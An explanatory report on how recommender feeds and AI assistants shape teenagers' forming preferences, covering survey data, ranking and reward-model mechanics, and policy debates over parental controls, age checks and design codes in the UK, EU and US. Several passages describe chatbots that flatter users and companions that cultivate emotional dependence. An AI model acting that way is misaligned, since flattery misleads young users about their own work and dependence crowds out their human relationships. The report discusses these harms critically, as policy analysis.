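# Designing AI systems for users whose preferences are still forming

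## Young users, forming preferences and the systems they use

Recommender systems and AI assistants adapt to what their users want, or seem to want. A recommender selects and ranks posts, videos or other items for each user, as on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. An assistant is a conversational AI system such as ChatGPT. A companion is an assistant that people build or use mainly as a social partner. Young users here are mainly those aged 13 to 17. Most American teenagers use both recommenders and assistants while their tastes, goals and values are still forming, partly under the influence of these systems. This is a problem for designers and regulators because a product that gives a 14-year-old what she wants today may also change what she wants at 20.

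Suppose a 15-year-old has a history essay due at 9 p.m. At 8:45 she pastes the question into an AI assistant, asks for a finished essay, changes a few words and hands it in. Later, in bed, she opens a video feed and is still swiping at 12:40 a.m.

Her present wish is what she asks for, clicks on or chooses now. She asks the assistant for a finished essay, and the feed's software infers from her scrolling that she wants another video. Neither wish is foolish, since a late essay loses marks and the videos may well be funny. A developing interest is something that matters to the person she is becoming, whether or not she wants it now. With the essay, it is the skill of building an argument from sources, which she can acquire only by practising. With the feed, it is sleep and the ability to decide for herself when to stop. A less obvious interest is having some say over what she comes to like,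 because the videos she watches at 15 are part of how she finds out.

*Schoolwork and Skills That Matter* (2026), a survey of 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 17 for Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that studies children's media, found that 70% use AI tools for schoolwork. Of those users, 63% get answers from the tool in some way, 25% sometimes use the answer unchanged, and 77% use AI for help that stops short of an answer, such as checking finished work. Two thirds agreed that AI helps them understand their schoolwork and not just finish it faster, while 39% felt they were missing out on learning. Those two shares add up to more than 100%, so at least a few teenagers hold both views. OpenAI's teen version of ChatGPT often responds to a homework request with a list of options that includes "Show me the answer", according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

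*Teens' Experiences on TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat* (Faverio, Park and Gottfried, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 US teenagers, found that 37% of teenage TikTok users think the app hurts the amount of sleep they get. Only 28% said they spend too much time on it, and 63% called their time about right. So at least 9% of users blame TikTok for lost sleep without thinking that they use it too much. Some of them may have decided that the fun is worth the lost sleep, and others may never have connected the lost sleep with how much time they spend on the app. Phone logs also show use during the night. *Passively sensing smartphone use in teens*, which drew on a long-running US study of adolescent development, found that 80% of participants with Android phones used an app between midnight and 5am on weeknights. One glance at a message would presumably count, so the figure doesn't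 show that they scrolled for hours.

### How many young people use these systems

The most detailed figures on AI use by age come from Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), its first census of AI use among children, with fieldwork in March 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) gives results by single year of age from a separate survey about free time. Pew's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) covers chatbots and social media together. *Violence and social media* (2026), from the Youth Endowment Fund, a charity concerned with violence among young people, covers England and Wales.

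| Source | Sample | Measure | Result by age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | 1,204 US children aged 9–17 | Has ever used a chatbot | 58% at 9–12; 71% at 13–15; 77% at 16–17 |
| Youth AI Safety Institute | 1,211 US children aged 9–17 | Has used a chatbot or companion | 36% at 9; 55% at 11; 73% at 13 |
| Faverio and Sidoti | 1,458 US teens aged 13–17 | Uses chatbots | 57% at 13–14; 68% at 15–17 |
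| Faverio and Sidoti | Same sample | Uses Instagram | 44% at 13–14; 75% at 15–17 |
| Youth Endowment Fund | Nearly 10,000 children aged 13–17 in England and Wales | Self-reported time on social media | 3.8 hours a day at 13; 4.8 at 17 |

Common Sense Media campaigns for stricter protection of children and runs the Youth AI Safety Institute. When it launched the institute in May, it named Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest among the funders and claimed full editorial independence (Common Sense Media, 2026). Still, its chatbot figures are not far from those of Pew, which takes no policy positions. The gap is about what one would expect from half a year of growth and a different question.

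Daily hours of use are harder to measure. The average in England and Wales was 4.3 hours, whereas the Survey Center on American Life (2026) reported at least 2.8 for American teenagers. Different survey questions could explain much of that gap. Teenagers also misjudge their own use. In the phone-log study, they averaged five hours a day on all apps, two hours more than they had estimated.

In Faverio and Sidoti's survey of American teenagers, 76% visited YouTube every day, 61% visited TikTok, and about three in ten used a chatbot. Teenagers most often use chatbots for schoolwork and looking things up, but some use them for more personal reasons. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that 12% of US teens had sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot. An earlier survey in England and Wales, reported in the Youth Endowment Fund's *AI and Teenagers*,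 found that 25% had used one for mental health support.

In the institute's survey, 77% of teenagers had used AI in their free time, yet only 11% of the teenage users said they enjoy it "a lot". The institute suggests that teenagers may regard AI as a tool, much like a word processor, or may feel ambivalent about using it. Common Sense Media (2026), summarising the same survey, reported a similar gap for most types of media, with far more young people using them than enjoying them a lot. This weakens the case for treating use as a sign of liking, which is roughly the assumption on which companies build recommenders.

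### How the systems learn from their users

A recommender learns from engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits. Whenever the app plays a video, it logs how long the user watches and whether she likes it, shares it or swipes away. Engineers use millions of these records to train a statistical model that predicts how a given user will respond to a given video. Training compares the model's predictions with what users did and adjusts its internal numbers until the errors shrink. To fill the next slot in the feed, the system narrows a huge catalogue to a short list, predicts the user's responses to each item, and combines them into a score for that item.

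A toy version of the score has two parts:

score = (chance that she finishes the video) + 3 × (chance that she likes it)

Suppose the model predicts a 30% chance that the girl will finish a chess lesson and a 10% chance that she will like it. If a like counts three times as much as a finish, the lesson scores 0.30 + (3 × 0.10) = 0.60. A prank clip with chances of 80% and 2% scores 0.80 + (3 × 0.02) = 0.86, so the clip goes first. If the engineers count a like ten times instead, the lesson scores 1.30 and the clip 1.00, so the lesson goes first. The company has changed the order by picking a new weight, even though the girl's behaviour and the predictions based on it are the same.

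Whatever she does next goes into the log and shapes later predictions. The log records her responses to what the system showed her, but contains little information about the videos it left out. It also doesn't clearly show whether she liked pranks all along or came to like them because of the feed. Researchers have built mathematical models of the second possibility, called a preference shift, in which what the system showed or said changes what a user wants. Platforms also collect other evidence, such as short surveys and "not interested" clicks, but they get far less of it than of watch time, because every swipe produces a record and few people stop to fill in a form.

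An assistant starts differently. Its developer first trains a model on a vast body of text to predict what comes next, then on example conversations in which a good assistant answers well. After that come the ratings. Human raters read two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and the developer trains a second model, which engineers call a reward model, to give each answer a score that matches those choices. In the standard version, if answer A has score a and answer B has score b, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

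1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a two-point lead means about an 88% chance. The developer then adjusts the assistant so that its answers earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier version. Developers now add other signals, including ratings by AI models that follow written rules, automatic checks on mathematics and code, and feedback from users. In Common Sense Media's AI census, 71% of the young people surveyed correctly said that chatbots might use what people tell them for training.

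In the history essay example, the weakness is that the rater sees only the request and two replies. A complete, fluent essay looks like a better response to "write my essay" than a set of questions about sources, and the rater can't see whether the student can write the next essay alone. The rater is also typically an adult doing paid work, so the approval being measured isn't the student's. Developers can make the scores favour teaching by telling raters to prefer it to finished answers when the user seems to be a student, but somebody has to decide to do this, just as somebody has to choose the weights in the feed.

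There are decent reasons to treat behaviour or approval as evidence of what people want. Economists have long inferred preferences from choices because a choice requires giving something up, while a statement may not. The method also keeps designers from substituting their own tastes for the user's. It works well enough for an adult who orders the same coffee every morning, but less well when a choice comes from something other than a settled preference, and designers cannot tell from a log of clicks where a choice came from.

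### What makes a preference a forming one

The simplest alternative source is a mistaken belief. The girl may hand in the assistant's essay because she thinks everything in it must be true. In the AI census, only 35% of children rejected the statement that AI can tell true things from false ones. Common Sense Media counts rejecting it as the correct answer. If someone shows her an invented quotation in the essay and she no longer wants to hand it in, her goal was sound and she lacked a fact.

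A passing impulse is different because a young user may not be missing any facts. She knows it is 12:40 a.m. and when school starts, but she wants one more video, and by breakfast she will wish she had stopped. Her wish to stop is more stable than the impulse, since she had it that afternoon and will have it again tomorrow. A designer can serve that wish by letting her set a limit in advance. Waiting also helps, because the impulse fades by itself.

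A forming preference is a taste, goal or value that is still unsettled and that experience, including use of the system, can readily change. A young user may have no firm answer, even when rested and well informed, about whether she likes history, whether she wants to be a good writer, or how much she cares about her looks. What she does over the next few years will help form her answers. An assistant that writes all her history essays takes away one way for her to discover that she likes history, while one that interests her in the fall of Rome may give her a liking she would not otherwise have had. A designer will struggle to stay neutral, because any ranking and any style of answer will give her some experiences and withhold others.

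In the AI census, 64% of the AI users aged 16 and 17 had already asked AI for advice on decisions about their future or goals. However, 75% of all the children surveyed would take such questions to a trusted adult first, and only 5% would take them to a chatbot first.

A single request can mix all of these. The girl may wrongly believe that the essay counts for nothing, panic about the deadline and be undecided about history. An interest differs from all three because it does not depend on what she wants. This makes the idea useful but also risky, because adults can pass off their own tastes as what a child will one day be glad of. It helps that teenagers name some of these interests themselves. When Common Sense Media asked its schoolwork sample which three skills would matter most for their future, 50% picked fact checking and critical thinking, 48% picked reading and understanding complex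 information, and 21% picked using AI tools effectively.

Adults also acquire new tastes when they move abroad, become parents or make new friends, and products change their habits too. Faverio and colleagues note, for example, that American adults increasingly get their news on TikTok. But a man of 45 who gives up jazz for country music usually has decades of listening to compare it with, and a job, a marriage and old friendships keep much of the rest of his life in place. A 15-year-old has less to compare with and fewer commitments that hold her other preferences steady, and she has yet to make most of the choices that will depend on them. These differences are a matter of degree, and a 16-year-old who has played the violin for ten years may know her own taste in music better than a newly divorced man of 45 knows his own preferences about almost anything. Concern about forming preferences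 therefore extends to adults, and any legal age limit will be too high for some people and too low for others.

There are three proposals for how a recommender or an assistant should weigh what a young user wants now against the interests that user is developing, and for what kind of oversight works. One is to leave the choice to young people and their parents, who know the particular child and have to live with the result. Another is to make companies redesign their products so that the default settings serve developing interests even when nobody in the family changes them. The third is to delay access until a set age. The rationale for delay, which a chapter of the World Happiness Report (2026) defends, is that adolescence is a "sensitive period" in which repeated experiences are especially likely to alter the growing brain.

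## The case for leaving choices to young people and their parents

The groups that want to leave these decisions to families have different reasons. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) is a Washington think tank that promotes policies to speed up innovation and raise productivity. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft among its larger donors, so several chatbot makers help fund its work. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, described its mission in a submission to the European Commission as ensuring that "technology supports freedom, justice, and innovation for all people of the world" (EFF, 2025). The America First Policy Institute, founded by former officials of the first Trump administration, wants parents to have more power over how their children use AI.

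EFF bases its case on teenagers' own rights. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children rights to expression, information and privacy, but the United States has never ratified it, so American opponents of restrictions rely on the First Amendment instead. When the European Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in 2025, EFF called them a major step towards social media bans that would undermine these rights. It is also odd to let teenagers vote while keeping them out of the discussion beforehand. *Privacy is For the Children (Too)*, an EFF article, gives the example of the UK, which plans to let people vote at 16 although platforms there already block some older teenagers from communicating online.

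Another argument for this view is that young people have an interest in learning to choose for themselves. A teenager presumably learns this by practising, and a rule that fixes her choices until she is 16 or 18 takes away some of that practice.

### The objections to age checks

To keep 14-year-olds out, a service has to check every user's age. EFF's *Age Verification and Age Gating Resource Guide* (2026) describes how some services estimate age from a face, a voice or a record of what the user watches and likes. If the software puts a girl somewhere between 15 and 19 and the limit is 18, the service can't tell whether she is old enough, so it asks for an identity document. EFF says age estimates are wrong more often for people with darker skin, and are frequently wrong for transgender people and people whose disabilities affect their appearance. Documents reveal a name and address as well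 as an age, and millions of American adults have no valid government ID. Thieves have already stolen data from companies that check ages.

EFF concludes that no available age-check method is fully private, fully accurate and open to everyone. ID checks at bars don't meet that standard either, but EFF points out that a doorman hands the card back, whereas an internet user can't confirm that a company has deleted her scan. ITIF is less worried about age estimation. In its report *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) calls estimation more private than an ID check and cites a 99.3% success rate with 13- to 17-year-olds for one company's tool. A single rate for that whole group is weak evidence of how well the tool works for users within a few months of a legal limit.

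Age checks also make it easier to restrict what young people may read. In June 2026 the US House of Representatives voted 267 to 117 to pass a package of bills called the KIDS Act, which would require platforms to enforce policies on subjects such as gambling, alcohol and cannabis. EFF expects cautious companies to remove too much. A teenager who wants advice about a parent's gambling problem, which is EFF's example, may have nobody at home to ask.

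The proposed EU KIDS Act would set a minimum age of 15 for opening one's own social media account and add duties on design and age checks (Dreyer, *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*). Writing for EFF in *EU Kids Act Won't Keep the Internet Accountable and Trustworthy*, Schmon (2026) objected that the bill would put online services behind age gates and reduce privacy for all users, including adults.

Michael Veale, a professor of technology law and policy at University College London, argues that the bill's definition of a social network may cover services few people think of as social media. Meineck (2026) summarises his paper in *Vier unbequeme Fragen an den Kids Act*, published by netzpolitik.org, a German news site that campaigns for digital rights. Veale's examples are Goodreads, where people review books, and Chess.com, which school chess clubs use for training and which may be covered because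 it has a forum and a chat function. A 12-year-old who loves chess could lose her account. The Commission concedes in its own impact assessment that age barriers could affect services built for minors and run in their best interests. But Veale takes no position on whether Europe needs such a law. He suggests that authorities name the services it covers, roughly as Australia does, so his criticism supports a narrower law at least as well as it supports having none.

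Some critics of the planned age checks protect children or personal data for a living. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, considers the checks unnecessary and not yet mature, according to *EU-Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor Alterskontrollen* (Meineck, 2026). *So breit ist die Kritik an Alterskontrollen im EU Kids Act* (Meineck, 2026) reports that the German child protection association and several parents' associations have also warned against them.

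### ITIF's recommendations for chatbots

Ambrose accepts that chatbots have harmed children and that the suicides of some young users show a need for regulation, but objects to rules that treat all children and all chatbots alike. Tobacco harms any child who smokes it, whereas a feature that is "addictive" or harmful for one child "may be valuable for another". Ambrose argues that parents can judge this better than legislators because they know how mature their child is, how closely an adult supervises her and what she uses the chatbot for. A legislator writing a rule for 14-year-olds doesn't know that one of them has an exam tomorrow or has just lost her best friend.

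The report makes ten recommendations and warns against eight policies. The main ones pair up as follows.

| Issue | Ambrose recommends | Ambrose opposes |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing who is a child | A "child flag" that parents switch on in the device | Age checks for all users |
| Talk of suicide | Referral to crisis services, and tighter limits on chatbots that nobody designed for the subject | Banning chatbots for all minors |
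| Long sessions | Time limits that parents can set | Time limits set by government |
| Flattery | A parental setting | Bans on sycophantic answers |
| Health and legal advice | Standards comparable to those for human professionals | Bans on giving such information |
| Advertising | Labels on paid content | Bans on targeted advertising |

Ambrose's main alternative to age checks is the child flag, a setting that Congress would require the makers of operating systems to offer. A parent would turn it on when setting up a phone, and the phone would signal to apps and websites that its user is underage. Services with age-restricted content would have to check for the signal and block that content for flagged users. Adults would not have to show ID, and parents would have only one setting to remember per device. But the flag would not protect children whose parents never turn it on.

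Ambrose also wants laws to distinguish AI companions from general-purpose assistants, so that a bill about emotional dependence doesn't regulate a shop's customer service bot. Ambrose's other recommendations are that schools and platforms teach children how to recognise reliable sources, and that Congress fund research on how companions affect them.

The benefits Ambrose describes are mostly for mental health. More than 122 million Americans live in areas with too few mental health professionals, and a chatbot is available at 3 a.m. when a friend or parent is not. A study that Ambrose cites found that one in eight adolescents uses chatbots for mental health advice, and McClain and colleagues found about the same share. These figures are evidence that many young people need help and that some seek it from chatbots, but not that the help works. Ambrose acknowledges that researchers know little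 about the effects.

The case for targeted safeguards also depends on how harm is spread among users. If most of it falls on a small group, measures for that group can prevent a lot of harm while burdening other users little. EFF adds that many fears about social media and young people's mental health lack robust evidence. But Ambrose's examples of harm come largely from court cases, which involve the worst outcomes. Milder harms, such as losing an hour of sleep or never learning to write an essay, go uncounted because people don't sue over them.

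### What adolescents say they want from AI

To give young people a say, it helps to ask them, as Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) did in *From Efficiency to Meaning*. In the summer of 2025, they ran seven online workshops of about two hours each with 23 Americans aged 14 to 17. The participants first imagined that their mother had just been diagnosed with celiac disease, which requires a lifelong gluten-free diet, and asked ChatGPT their questions. They then designed an AI tool for 2035 to help her. Finally, they imagined having symptoms themselves and drew a storyboard of how AI might support them.

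The young participants wanted the AI to offer options and leave the decision to them. A 15-year-old, called Sarah in the study, asked for links to a school therapist, scholarly articles or the Instagram page of someone living with the disease. Most wanted a human doctor to make any diagnosis, and a 17-year-old said the AI should tell him to contact one. Several hoped it would help them start a difficult conversation with an adult, though others saw no need for this because they could talk to their mother. They also wanted to decide when to use the AI.

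They split evenly over whether an AI should give emotional support directly. Some compared the AI to a therapist, and one wanted it to support him "unconditionally". Others found it unsettling for a machine to act human and wanted it to stick to facts.

This is some evidence that teenagers want more than quick answers, and it fits the finding in Common Sense Media's schoolwork survey that many value help with understanding. But the sample is small, and the researchers recruited mainly from university summer programmes in subjects such as healthcare careers and computer science, which probably attract unusually motivated students. Some participants also misunderstood the technology. One 15-year-old believed that ChatGPT gathers information from the internet and does not generate its own. It is also easier for a teenager to value her independence when she is describing her ideal health tool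 to researchers than when she has an essay due in 15 minutes.

### When a teenager and a parent disagree

The argument so far has ignored disagreement within families. Most workshop participants were happy for relatives to share health data, but that data concerned a mother's diet. Lee and colleagues deliberately left mental health for a later study, and they note earlier research in which adolescents shared much of their health information with their parents but resisted sharing all of it.

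Suppose a 16-year-old in a devout family asks an assistant whether she can stop believing in God and stay close to her parents. She doesn't want them to see the answer. Her parents may reasonably want to know what a company's product tells their daughter about God, especially if her beliefs are still forming and a few conversations could shift them. Yet if she expects them to read the chat, she may not ask, or she may ask on a service with fewer safeguards. A boy who wonders whether he is gay or a girl who thinks she might be pregnant faces the same problem.

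The CHATBOT Act, a US Senate bill from April 2026, would give parents more control. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026), a minor would need verifiable parental consent to open a chatbot account. Teenagers could have a Family Account, and those without one would get the most protective settings. The bill would also give parents tools to "easily monitor, analyze, and understand" how a child or teenager uses a chatbot.

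America First Policy Institute's *Child Safety Through Parental Authority* argues that AI companies give parents too few tools for seeing and controlling what a chatbot does with their child, so parents must either block AI or let their child use it unsupervised. Ambrose praises the bill for giving parents a larger role but warns against its collection of chat logs. Many young people use chatbots to discuss sexuality or health because they feel unsafe raising these subjects at home, and logs are most dangerous for those whose parents do not have their interests at heart. Molly Buckley of EFF, in a post on *Molly Buckley's Techdirt Profile*, objects to parental consent rules because companies must collect extra data to verify consent and often link the parent's and child's accounts. Veale thinks the EU bill could endanger children in difficult families.

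Parents can monitor a child's conversations without seeing full transcripts. The America First Policy Institute notes that some parents want to hear from the company only if their child talks about self-harm or something equally serious. Such an alert would keep the 16-year-old's question about God private. But if parents choose the setting, the teenagers with the most reason to keep a secret may well get the least privacy, because strict parents will tend to choose strict monitoring.

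The UN Convention offers a partial answer in its principle of evolving capacities, under which guidance should give way to self-direction as a child matures. A product could apply it by showing parents the topics of a 13-year-old's chats and sending only safety alerts once she is 16. Ambrose says older adolescents need more autonomy and room to explore their identities, but sets no age at which parents should stop reading the logs. A schedule based on age also wouldn't help a 13-year-old who needs to ask about her father if he can see the topics of her chats.

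### Choices that the product has already shaped

Critics reply that a choice deserves less deference when the product helped to shape it. For example, in a report defending flattering chatbots, Ambrose cites an experiment in *Science* in which users preferred sycophantic models even when these gave bad advice, and infers that users are most likely to enjoy affirming language paired with safe systems. But the experiment is evidence only of what users want now. A 15-year-old who is working out whether she writes well needs accurate feedback, and a chatbot that praises every paragraph gives her a reason to keep using it while leaving her less able to judge her own work.

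Parents choose under pressure too. In *Why Parental Consent Policies for Social Media Do Not Help Families* (2026), Haidt, Shea and colleagues, who campaign for age limits, describe a collective trap in which each family allows social media because the others have. In a 2025 Harris Poll that Haidt's team helped to run, 54% of American parents said they had felt they had to give their children social media for this reason, not because they thought the child was ready. The paper also cites an experiment with college students, who wanted $55 to give up TikTok if everyone else stayed on it but would have paid $24 to have it switched off for all the participants at their university, including themselves. College students are older than the children at issue, but the result shows that people can use a product every day and still prefer that it didn't exist.

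Parental controls do not remove this pressure, because it comes from what other families allow. The pressure is probably weaker for AI assistants, since a girl without ChatGPT can still talk to her friends. But schoolwork may create a different pressure if her classmates hand in polished AI essays and she is graded against them.

Many parents never use parental controls, and those who do can find that the controls fail, a problem the California State Assembly's *Online Safety Controls* (2026) addresses. The America First Policy Institute describes a lawsuit involving an autistic boy whose parents had banned social media at home and set his Apple device to block apps rated above 12+. The App Store rated Character.AI, a companion app, at 12+, so the block did not stop him from downloading it at 15.

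Ambrose replies that the tools should be better and easier to use. The report concedes that some features, such as rewards for logging in every day, exploit children's inability to see that a company is manipulating them. Colorado's HB 1263 prohibits rewards at unpredictable intervals that encourage engagement, but Ambrose would rather require platforms to give parents controls that reduce the risk. This lets families who disagree about what is harmful choose different settings, but families who never open the settings are left with the company's default.

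EFF points out that knowing a user is 14 won't stop her from posting her address or scrolling too long, so an age check alone does little about such risks. It wants Congress to pass a strong privacy law for people of all ages, starting with a ban on advertising that tracks them across the web. Companies would then earn less from tracking teenagers, but they could still sell ordinary ads and would still profit from keeping teenagers on the app. Ambrose opposes even a ban on targeted advertising to minors, arguing that these ads fund free services that poorer households depend on.

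## The case for redesigning products: age-appropriate design codes

Parental controls don't help a teenager whose parents never use them, so supporters of redesign start with the company's default settings. They think a 15-year-old should have a video feed and an AI assistant, and that companies must design both to serve her developing interests from the day she signs up. A company can do this better than her parents because it knows how each feature works and can measure how a change affects millions of users. A new default also applies to all her classmates at once, so no family has to be the first to set limits.

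The main legal tool is an age-appropriate design code, a law or official set of rules on how companies must design online services that children use. The UK wrote the first one, and several American states have copied parts of it. The UK code mostly protects personal data. Newer measures deal directly with endless feeds and, in one European proposal, with chatbots that act like friends.

### The UK Children's Code

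Section 123 of the Data Protection Act 2018 required the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, to write the Age Appropriate Design Code. The code has 15 standards. It took effect in September 2020, and companies had a year to adapt.

The code covers apps, games, social networks, streaming services, search engines and connected toys that people under 18 are likely to use, even if the company meant them for adults. It also covers AI assistants, although the ICO wrote it two years before ChatGPT appeared. A company must either establish its users' ages with a certainty that fits the risks or give all users the protections meant for children.

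The ICO enforces the data protection law behind the code, not the code itself. But the ICO and the courts must take the code into account when they judge whether a company has handled children's data lawfully. The ICO can order a company to change its practices and, for serious breaches, fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Five of the standards matter most for a video feed.

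| Standard | Duty | What it could change for a 15-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Best interests | Treat the child's interests as a primary consideration in design | Engineers check whether a new ranking costs teenagers sleep before they launch it |
| High-privacy defaults | Start children on the most protective settings | Her account is private until she opens it up |
| Profiling off by default | Don't use her data to predict her tastes unless she switches this on or the company has a compelling reason | The feed starts without her viewing history |
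| Limits on nudges | Don't steer children towards weaker privacy | "Personalise my feed" is no bigger or brighter than "No thanks" |
| Data minimisation | Collect only what the service she is using needs | The app doesn't log her location to choose videos |

The profiling standard goes furthest into how a recommender works, but turning profiling off may mean that a girl with an unusual interest sees less of it. In the toy feed described earlier, where a like counts three times as much as a finish, the chess lesson scored 0.60 and the prank clip 0.86. Without the girl's history, the system might use averages for all users. Suppose 8% of them finish the lesson and 2% like it, while 70% finish the clip and 5% like it. The lesson now scores 0.08 + (3 × 0.02) = 0.14 and the clip 0.70 + (3 × 0.05) = 0.85, so the clip still ranks first, by a much wider margin. She would do better with a feed that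 shows the newest videos from accounts she follows, but she has to find those accounts first.

Companies also have a way around the standard. The code doesn't require a company to let users turn off data use that its core service needs, and a video app can argue that personalized recommendations are its core service. The ICO warned that it would examine such arguments closely. In March 2025 it opened an investigation into how TikTok uses the data of 13- to 17-year-olds to recommend videos.

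The limit on nudges applies only to choices about privacy, not to prompts to watch another video. The standard on harmful uses of data is more relevant. In explaining it, the ICO discourages companies from using children's data to keep them engaged and recommends features such as a pause button. But endless scrolling can work without any personal data, so a data protection code can do little to limit it.

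### The EU's guidelines for platforms

Article 28 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms open to minors to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. Micro and small companies are exempt. The duty was so general, Dreyer notes, that platforms only learned what it meant in practice when the European Commission published guidelines in July 2025. The guidelines contain more than 60 pages of measures, such as making minors' accounts private and switching off features that can lead to excessive use (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*).

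Under the guidelines, recommenders should give more weight to what minors tell the platform, for instance by choosing topics or answering a survey, than to what it infers from watch time. Minors should also be able to reset their feeds. If the girl in the toy feed ticks chess in a list of topics, and the engineers add 0.5 to the score of any video on a ticked topic, the chess lesson rises from 0.60 to 1.10 and passes the prank clip at 0.86. This gives her some say over what she comes to like, which a feed built on watch time doesn't. Choosing topics doesn't protect her if she picks extreme dieting, so the guidelines also recommend that platforms reduce minors' exposure to harmful content.

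The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them as a "reference" for judging whether platforms comply, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants to push online platforms to adapt their interface*. They cover safeguards on certain AI features, and an evaluation is planned for 2026 (European Parliament, 2026). Members of the Parliament want to go further, and their demands include a ban on engagement-based recommenders for minors (European Parliament, *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*).

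In early 2026, the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the recommender system. TikTok can respond before the Commission decides. The Commission also opened proceedings under the act against Snapchat over the protection of minors, as Galissaire recounts.

### The design duties in the EU KIDS Act

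The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, would make some of these measures binding. It mostly concerns design, though it would also set minimum ages for social media accounts. Under Article 9, as Galissaire describes it, social media and video platforms must not operate in ways intended or likely to encourage compulsive use by minors. The article lists autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications meant to pull minors back, rewards for posting or livestreaming, and pressure to return regularly or lose a benefit. That pressure would presumably include a "streak" that a girl loses by skipping one day. LaCasse's *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* also lists feeds based on profiling and push notifications during sleeping hours among the banned features.

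Companies would have to apply the duties to every user unless they have used age assurance (any method of establishing a user's age) to show that the person is over 18. An adult who doesn't want to prove her age would get the version for minors.

The biggest change is that the proposal shifts the burden of proof to very large platforms, which would have to show that their services are safe by design. They would submit compliance plans to the Commission and have an independent auditor examine each new product or service. The Commission could order corrections based on the audit. LaCasse reports that investigations would have to end within 90 days and that fines could reach 6% of worldwide annual revenue. Shifting the burden addresses a practical problem with the older codes, because a regulator outside the company can't easily see how a change in ranking weights affected teenagers' use at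 night.

Dreyer points out that the focus on design also has a legal purpose. Member states have traditionally decided which content is unsuitable for children, as part of their power over culture. Rules about notifications and default settings don't depend on national views of content, so the Commission can base them on the EU's power to regulate its internal market. The proposal exempts non-profit encyclopedias, educational and scientific services, open-source platforms and public authorities. It also leaves out messaging apps, though Dreyer thinks a considerable share of the risk from unwanted contact arises there.

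The proposal adds duties for chatbots that no earlier code contained. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) describes Article 14, which covers companions and general-purpose chatbots open to minors. Providers must avoid features that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, a chatbot may not use what a minor told it in earlier conversations, unless safety requires it. Providers must assess risks before launch, and all but micro and small companies must keep monitoring them afterwards. A social network or game with a built-in chatbot may not switch it on automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, said chatbots could no longer play the role of "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise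 les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

Roeingh sees two difficulties. The first is judging where attachment turns into dependency. A companion may remember that a girl was lonely yesterday, tell her it missed her and promise always to be there. No single message is clearly harmful, but after months of them she may rely on it at the expense of her friends. A provider has to predict this before launch, and the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. The second is that warm, agreeable replies can result from how developers train a model, which Article 14 doesn't expressly address. A company could therefore remove the companion's pet name and its promises while still training it to give the answers users rate most highly.

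The other difficulty is memory. A chatbot that remembers a recurring fear or a favourite song can feel like someone who knows the user. But one that forgets last night's conversation about suicide may miss what matters most today, which is why the proposal makes an exception for safety. Switching memory off by default may also weaken AI tutoring, which serves a student's developing interests well, because a tutor that recalls her mistakes from last week can help her more than one that starts afresh.

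The duties Roeingh describes do not directly cover an assistant that writes a student's history essay, because it does not simulate a relationship. A regulator could still apply them to it by counting the student's lost practice among the risks that providers must assess, but that would be a broad reading.

### American state codes and the courts

California's legislature unanimously passed its code in 2022. It applies to online services that people under 18 are likely to use, with penalties of up to $2,500 per child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta, Snap and TikTok, sued before the code took effect, and a federal court blocked all of it in September 2023. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted most of that order but kept the block on a duty to assess and reduce risks to children.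 The lower court then blocked the whole law a second time. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit's *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026) again lifted most of that order.

The state can now enforce several provisions while the case continues. The law firm Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) lists among them high-privacy defaults, privacy notices that children can understand, and a visible signal when someone is tracking a child. Companies must also estimate users' ages or give everybody the privacy protections meant for children. The rule on defaults is still in dispute, and Loeb & Loeb's *Ninth Circuit Rules Parts of California Age-Appropriate Design Code Are Effective* explains that NetChoice appears to regard it as blocked because it contains the phrase "best interests".

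The courts still block California from enforcing its limits on default profiling and its bans on using a child's data in harmful ways and on manipulative interface designs. Those provisions would have changed the girl's feed most. The provisions California can enforce protect her privacy but leave the ranking of her videos largely unchanged.

Vermont passed its code in 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law gives companies a duty of care over how their design and use of data affect minors, and it leaves important details to the state's attorney general. In 2026 the attorney general proposed two rules. One identifies addictive design practices that companies may not use on minors, and the other sets out how companies may determine a user's age. On 2 October the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group that helped write the law, asked the attorney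 general to name the abusive practices more specifically and suggested ways to make age checks more private.

The final rules came out later that month, according to NetChoice, which sued on 24 November. Sugue (2026) reports NetChoice's complaint, in *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law*, that companies still don't know which methods of age assurance will satisfy the state. NetChoice also reads the law as barring websites from using information about a minor to tailor a service, which it fears could stop them from finding and removing underage accounts. An exception for age assurance would meet that objection without changing the rest of the code. Governor Phil Scott expected legal scrutiny when he signed the bill and, by NetChoice's account, said the delayed start would leave time to clarify it.

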